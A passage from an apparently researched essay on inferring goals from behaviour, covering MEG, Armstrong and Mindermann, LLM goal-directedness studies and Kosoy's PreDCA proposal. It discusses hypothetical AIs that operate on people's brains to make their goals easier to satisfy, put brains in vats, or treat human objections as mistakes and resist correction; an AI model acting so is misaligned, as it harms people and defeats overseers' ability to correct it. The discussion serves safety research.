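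One experiment enlarged the goal region along the top row and the right-hand column and measured optimal policies, with results in nats.

| Length of the goal region | True goal | Best goal the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is generally weaker evidence of a goal. The network's results stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the true goal does. The search can also miss the best goal, as it did in the first row.

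For the longest region, the network's goal leads by 16.5 nats, or about 24 bits. Subtracting description length from MEG would reverse this only if the network's goal took at least 24 more bits to describe, which seems unlikely if describing it only requires listing a few squares on a small grid.

In the other experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. When the probability of a random move was 0.1, the true goal had a MEG of only 2.4, while the network found a goal with a MEG of 26.1. The true goal's figure is probably low because the models predict that an agent will fall off the cliff much less often than it takes a harmless detour, and random moves cause both kinds of mistake. The network could choose a goal for which the same mistakes mattered less. When the probability was 0.9, both figures were below 0.1.

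*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* says the underlying difficulty is distinguishing goals that differ in their level of detail, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. MEG gives no preference to the less detailed goal when the more detailed one predicts better. The net score does, but the sweets example showed that this preference can be too weak.

### Outcomes that record the actions

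A goal defined without action variables can sometimes still depend on the actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, considers agents that choose partly at random, to a known degree. For such agents, every policy that gives each action a positive probability is optimal for some reward on states and actions. One such reward is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the action, which is a copying goal for an agent that randomises.

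If the reward can depend only on the state, the policy has to satisfy a set of equations. With 100 states and four actions, there are 300 equations, three for each state, and only 100 unknowns. Most policies therefore aren't optimal for any reward of this kind, so an observer could discover that a system has no goal of the permitted type.

That advantage disappears if each state includes a full record of what the system has done. In a maze, footprints would be a sufficient record. Rewarding states that contain the right record rewards each action one step later, so every policy is again optimal for some reward.

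The restriction can also exclude real goals. Someone who dances for pleasure values the dancing itself, so an observer who considers only later outcomes will miss that goal.

The net score doesn't require a list of permitted variables. A goal can refer to actions if its description is short, so the dancer's goal is still allowed, while a patternless copying goal gets a low net score. But the choice of programming language has some of the same effect as such a list, because it makes some variables easier to describe than others. "Reach the exit" took 8 bits in the maze example because exits are easy to describe in the language assumed there.

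MEG also has a built-in baseline, the uniformly random policy, and shares that baseline's weaknesses. For example, a machine that can only turn left has a MEG of 15 bits for reaching an exit at the end of 20 left turns.

### Later measures for language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. They define goal-directedness as

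(actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To use invented figures, if random choices give 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. Models measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

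This approach handles limited ability better than MEG does, but it requires more information because the observer must know both the goal and the system's abilities. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so contrived goals never become candidates.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also gave GPT-OSS-20B a known goal, reaching a square in a grid. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards it. An observer who considers only the goal square as a possible target will treat these moves as errors, whereas one who also considers the key may conclude that getting it is one of the model's goals. Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioural tests aren't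 enough and that researchers should also examine a model's internal representations.

### Assumptions that people share

Restricting goals to outcomes doesn't help with the person who eats every sweet in sight, because having eaten a sweet is an outcome too. For such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding normative assumptions about which goals a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

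Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already rely on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Their evidence is that people's judgements of one another often agree, even though the theorem that any goal fits any policy applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of these assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. People's agreement is good evidence that shared assumptions exist, but not that there are few of them.

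Current methods for inferring goals are usually given a lot of information in advance. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers an agent's preferences among six categories of activity and its beliefs about which of 24 places are available. It takes both lists as given and assumes that agents follow nearly the shortest path to their goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) doesn't assume that agents plan well. It learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which can include systematic mistakes, and compares new behaviour with each policy. But someone has to choose the candidate goals and provide demonstrations of each. Both methods avoid contrived goals because nobody includes them among the candidates.

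Making a contrived goal unlikely may not be enough if a machine acts on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can force a person to pursue a new goal, for instance through brain surgery. Most people would say the person's real goal hasn't changed. On a "twisted" interpretation, the person wants the original goal if left alone and the new one after surgery.

Suppose the machine gives the twisted interpretation a probability of 1 percent. Left alone, the person achieves 0.5 on the original goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine chooses a new goal that is easy to satisfy completely and lowers the result on the original goal only to 0.499. Operating then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, so a machine that maximises expected utility will operate. (The figures are again invented.)

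The net score could make this worse, because a complete policy includes the person's behaviour after surgery. The twisted goal fits that behaviour better than the original goal does, so it can get the better score, just as the exception for sweets did.

### Alice's poker hand

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate one possible normative assumption, that the parts of a person's decision process mean what they appear to mean. Alice is playing against Bob and has a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can call or fold, and she calls.

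In this situation, two opposite goals would each explain why Alice calls. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger hand.

Alice's decision process could show whether she wants money or Bob. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and she calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and she calls when that chance is *below* one half, she seems to want Bob.

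This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. If the label were "chance of losing" instead, the first process would describe an Alice who wants to lose and misjudges her cards. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as the symbol grounding problem, which asks what connects a symbol inside a system to the thing it stands for. The problem is harder for a brain, which has no labels.

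One could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that people who interpret such behaviour already make many normative assumptions. Levine describes a similar dependence between goals and beliefs. If an observer knows that an agent wants to cure a patient, the observer can infer how effective the agent thinks each treatment is from the point at which it switches between them.

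In Kosoy's weighting, the result depends on how the observer assumes Alice judges the hands, which is specified through the beliefs ζ. Calling counts in favour of the money goal if she is assumed to judge hands by the cards, but in favour of the goal of letting Bob win if she is assumed to judge them by his confidence.

### Interpreting people in order to help them

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* presents preferences as an interpretation that an observer adopts to satisfy someone rather than to predict them. Normative assumptions are part of that interpretation, so they shouldn't be judged by how well they predict behaviour.

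People use empathy for both purposes. Armstrong suggests that people's goals, their reflections on those goals and their expectations of how others will behave evolved together, because one process could evolve more easily than separate ones. Because machines don't have this history, Armstrong wants to build something like human empathy into them so that they separate preferences from mistakes as people do.

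In the comments, Veedrac maintained that liking one thing more than another is an objective emotional state, and asked whether a superintelligent observer that fully understood conscious experience would still find no particular preferences in people. Armstrong thought it was enough for people to have preferences in a subjective sense, which they could define through empathy and self-reflection. In practice, either view means that a machine needs something the policy doesn't contain, whether that is facts about feelings or a copy of human judgement.

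An observer can introduce such judgements into the net score through the baseline, even though the score appears not to depend on them. In the example with 900 healthy choices and 100 sweets, health with an exception for sweets scored 435 bits higher than plain health against a uniform baseline.

Suppose instead that the baseline contains only policies that eat every sweet in sight and choose at random otherwise. Both goals then score 900 bits, because a policy in this baseline has to match the person's other 900 choices by chance to do as well on either goal. Plain health takes 20 bits to describe and the goal with the exception takes 50, so plain health comes out 30 bits ahead. The behaviour and the two goals haven't changed, but by leaving out every policy that resists a sweet, the observer has assumed that the person couldn't have resisted.

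## Reading goals from a program, and the use Kosoy makes of it

Kosoy's score assumes that an observer knows what counts as a system's observations and actions. This is obvious for the hallway robot, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks where the boundary lies for a person. A person's output could be muscle contractions or the signals leaving the brain, and it is unclear whether an inner monologue counts. To answer this, Kosoy starts from hypotheses about the whole universe and looks for the programs running in it. A program also determines what a system would do in situations that never arise, which a record of behaviour can't show.

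### Which programs are running

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published this approach in 2021 under the name infra-Bayesian physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected result across the set is highest. Kosoy explained the theory to Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. To test whether the world is running a program, one compares how the world would look if the program gave different outputs. If it would look the same, there is no reason to think the program is running.

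Suppose a camera films the hallway robot. If the robot's program responded to a green lamp with "left", the camera would show the robot at the left door with probability 0.9. If it responded with "right", the probability would be 0.2. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the program is running on that input with a probability of at least 0.7. An agent that knows its own code can locate itself in the same way. If a hypothesis implies that the universe runs the agent's code with a red room as input, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

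### Scoring a program

Kosoy and Appel define the intelligence of a program G as

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[ L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ) ],

where π is a random policy from the baseline ξ. The other symbols have these meanings:

- ⌜G⌝ is the code of the program, and G\* is the policy that the program actually carries out.
- ζ is a prior over hypotheses about the universe.
- L is a loss function, which is a goal with the sign reversed, so lower values are better. It depends on which programs are running and what they output.
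- L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) is the expected loss if the program with code ⌜G⌝ behaved according to π, taking the worst case wherever a hypothesis allows several distributions.

This is the plain score with expected loss in place of expected utility. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both ξ and ζ.

The formula includes the code because it identifies the events in the universe that depend on this system's choices, and because the loss function may refer to it. A goal such as "my own happiness", unlike "Alice's happiness", depends on who holds it. If Alice and Bob are both selfish, the same loss function can describe them both, and the code inserted determines whose happiness it refers to. If the loss function couldn't refer to the code, a description of Alice's selfish goal would have to contain enough information to identify her.

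Defining goals over programs also lets an agent have goals about things it never observes. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its own code on the inputs it would receive during a pleasant bath, and a kinder one might want the same for programs that represent other people. A drawback is that a perfect simulation of something counts as the thing itself.

Letting goals refer to the code seems to create a new loophole in inferring goals. One such goal is "behave exactly as this code behaves when someone runs it". The formula varies the policy but keeps the code fixed, so only policies that match G\* achieve this goal. In the earlier figures, an ordinary copying goal for a person would take about a million bits. This one needs only an instruction to run the code it receives, which might take 100 bits. Its net score would be close to a million, far above the 350,000 for the person's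 values.

The definition takes L as given, so this isn't a flaw in it, but an observer who subtracts the length of L would need an extra rule. The rule could, for instance, let goals use the program's code only to find where the program is running and what it experiences, as Kosoy and Appel's example of a selfish loss does.

### Whether identical behaviour can hide different goals

Kosoy describes the plain measure as purely behavioural, since it depends only on the policy. Kosoy argues that the version that scores programs is far from purely behavioural, even though the code mainly shows where the system is. The agents in the theory can run other programs on a computer and read the results. Running a program counts as an action and reading its result as an observation, so the policy covers the system's calculations as well as its movements and, in Kosoy's words, reflects the agent's "conscious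 thoughts".

In the maze whose exit lies at the end of 20 left turns, a machine with a stuck switch and a machine that studies the map behave identically. But the second machine runs a route-finding program and would have turned right if the answer had been "right", whereas the stuck machine would have turned left regardless. Once calculations count as actions and observations, the two machines have different policies, and an observer can attribute different goals to them.

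An observer could abuse this freedom by crediting the stuck switch with imaginary calculations, so Kosoy requires that the calculations run somewhere in the physical world. The observer also has to specify which events count as the system consulting its computer, and Kosoy suggests that a more complex specification may have to lower the score. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* speculates that a mature version of the theory would treat some of people's inner mental life as input and output of this kind.

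Reading a program provides useful extra evidence, but it doesn't settle the cases that behaviour left open. Someone who eats a sweet while thinking "I shouldn't" may be failing to pursue health, or may have a goal that makes an exception for sweets and places no value on heeding such thoughts. The calculations behind Alice's call in the poker game also needed interpreting. An observer who reads a program has more behaviour to explain, and still has to assume something about how the system plans.

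### An AI that infers the goals of its makers

Kosoy's main use for the measure is a proposed design for a safe AI. The original version, PreDCA, stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would carry out four steps:

1. Find its precursors, which are the agents that could have prevented it from existing by following a different policy.
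2. Classify them. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it picks out the humans.
3. Infer the humans' utility functions from their programs, using the combination of score and simplicity.
4. Act on an aggregate of those utility functions.

The second step defends against manipulation. An AI might come to believe that it lives in a simulation whose operator can reward or punish it. Under this hypothesis, the operator is one of the AI's precursors, so the AI would notice an unfamiliar kind of agent among its precursors and reject the hypothesis.

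Inferring goals from precursors also partly solves the problem of Armstrong and Mindermann's machine, which operates on people to make them easier to satisfy. Surgery replaces one program with another, and only the program from before the AI's intervention counts, so what the patient wants afterwards is irrelevant. This solution doesn't extend as easily to persuasion, because a persuasive message is an ordinary input to the original program, and the response to it is part of that program's policy.

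By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal physicalist superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but much more effectively. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* simplifies the task to a single user, whom the AI identifies by cause and effect. If the AI starts up in a room with the user, the user can see everything the AI displays, and the AI can see much of what the user does. No other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI early in the AI's history. The AI discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one, infers the user's goal in each of the others, and maximises the expected result.

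Different hypotheses may contain different users, so Kosoy adds an optional bargaining step. The AI would infer each possible user's beliefs as well as their goal, and look for a policy that improves on the original plan by every user's standards.

### What a wrong goal would do

A commenter on *PreDCA* describes how the third step could fail. Suppose that under one candidate goal it would be good to put everyone's brain in a vat and make it feel happy, while a longer goal rules this out. An ordinary person's policy does about equally well on both, so the shorter goal is more probable. If ruling out the vats takes 30 extra bits, the shorter goal is about a billion times as probable.

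The commenter's assumption is plausible because, as with the shopper and the peanuts, people rarely face a decision that depends on the difference, though a powerful AI might face one immediately.

Kosoy has suggested choosing cautiously between the remaining goals, and adding a "Hippocratic principle" that keeps the AI from causing catastrophes out of ignorance. Either might prevent the vats, but a cautious choice helps only if the AI still takes the longer goal seriously when the odds against it are a billion to one.

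Another reader pointed out that a uniform baseline can cause a different error. It would favour the copying goal for anyone whose policy contains more two-way choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, because each choice raises that goal's score by one bit without making the goal longer. An AI that adopted this goal would have no reason to help the person do better than they already do. The simplicity baseline Kosoy prefers avoids this error, apart from the loophole for goals that can read the code.

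Kosoy lists three main weaknesses of the proposal: the definition of a precursor may have serious conceptual gaps, the classifier may not be feasible, and the AI would be hard to correct. One known gap in the definition arises because testing whether someone is a precursor means asking what would have happened if they had acted differently. If a hypothesis makes it certain that this person built the AI, the question contradicts the hypothesis, so the definition could miss the most obvious makers. Kosoy tentatively suggests also asking the question under vaguer versions of the hypothesis.

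Kosoy had no concrete plan for the classifier and expected to need knowledge from outside computer science, such as a rough model of the human brain. The third weakness makes errors in the inferred goal more dangerous. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its makers, it will defer to them only as far as that goal requires. If someone objected to the vats, the AI could treat the objection as a mistake. Kosoy hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger, and doubts that "correctability" is a well-defined property to aim for.

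### Goals that can't object to anything

The original theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. Under the *monotonicity principle*, running more programs can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green one. It must rank experiencing neither as the worst outcome and experiencing both as the best, though it may prefer either room to the other.

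The restriction arises because the agent can never be sure that a program is not running, since a more detailed description of the world might reveal that it is. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted a program not to run, it would always assume that the program was running, whatever the agent did.

As a result, no world can be worse than nothing, and a selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome. Many people would disagree. They might think, for example, that a world containing only suffering would be worse than nothing. An observer using this theory could not attribute that view to them and would have to infer some other goal.

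Kosoy considered three ways to proceed. The first is to treat people as agents of the physicalist kind and either explain away their apparent objections or change the theory. The second is to treat people as ordinary agents, whose goals depend on their own actions and observations, and build the AI on a new theory that gives the user's point of view a special status. The third is to translate the user's goal into the nearest one the principle allows. The AI would then ignore the user's wish that certain programs not run, though Kosoy thinks this might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong reason to run them.

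*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) removed the restriction by changing how the theory determines which programs are running. The original rule keeps every possibility with additional running programs, up to the one in which all programs run. Ogren's "conservative" rule starts from the possibilities with no more running programs than the physical description requires, and adds others only where needed for consistency. An agent can then be confident that a program isn't running, so it makes sense for the agent to want a program not to run.

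Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Under the original rule, a more detailed description of the world can only narrow the uncertainty about which programs are running, and they thought this would no longer be true after the change.

Ogren's revision lets an observer describe people's goals more faithfully, but it also admits more wrong candidates. The monotonicity principle excludes the exact reverse of any goal that depends on which programs run, because the reverse would prefer fewer of them. It never fully solved the problem of reversed goals, since someone who prefers the red room could still appear to prefer the green one. Without the principle, the exact reverse becomes a candidate again, and the observer has to rely entirely on the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

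In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the research group CORAL, Kosoy calls physicalist superimitation "one candidate approach" to a provably safe AI. The group mainly studies how learning algorithms exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own computations, and how several agents interact. The second topic bears on whether a system's goals can be worked out from its calculations, but none of the three is mainly about inferring goals. A CORAL member also discussed "computational superimitation", apparently a newer name for the method, in an online reply on the group's behalf. The member hoped to see superintelligence built on some form of it, but only after the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have passed extensive tests.
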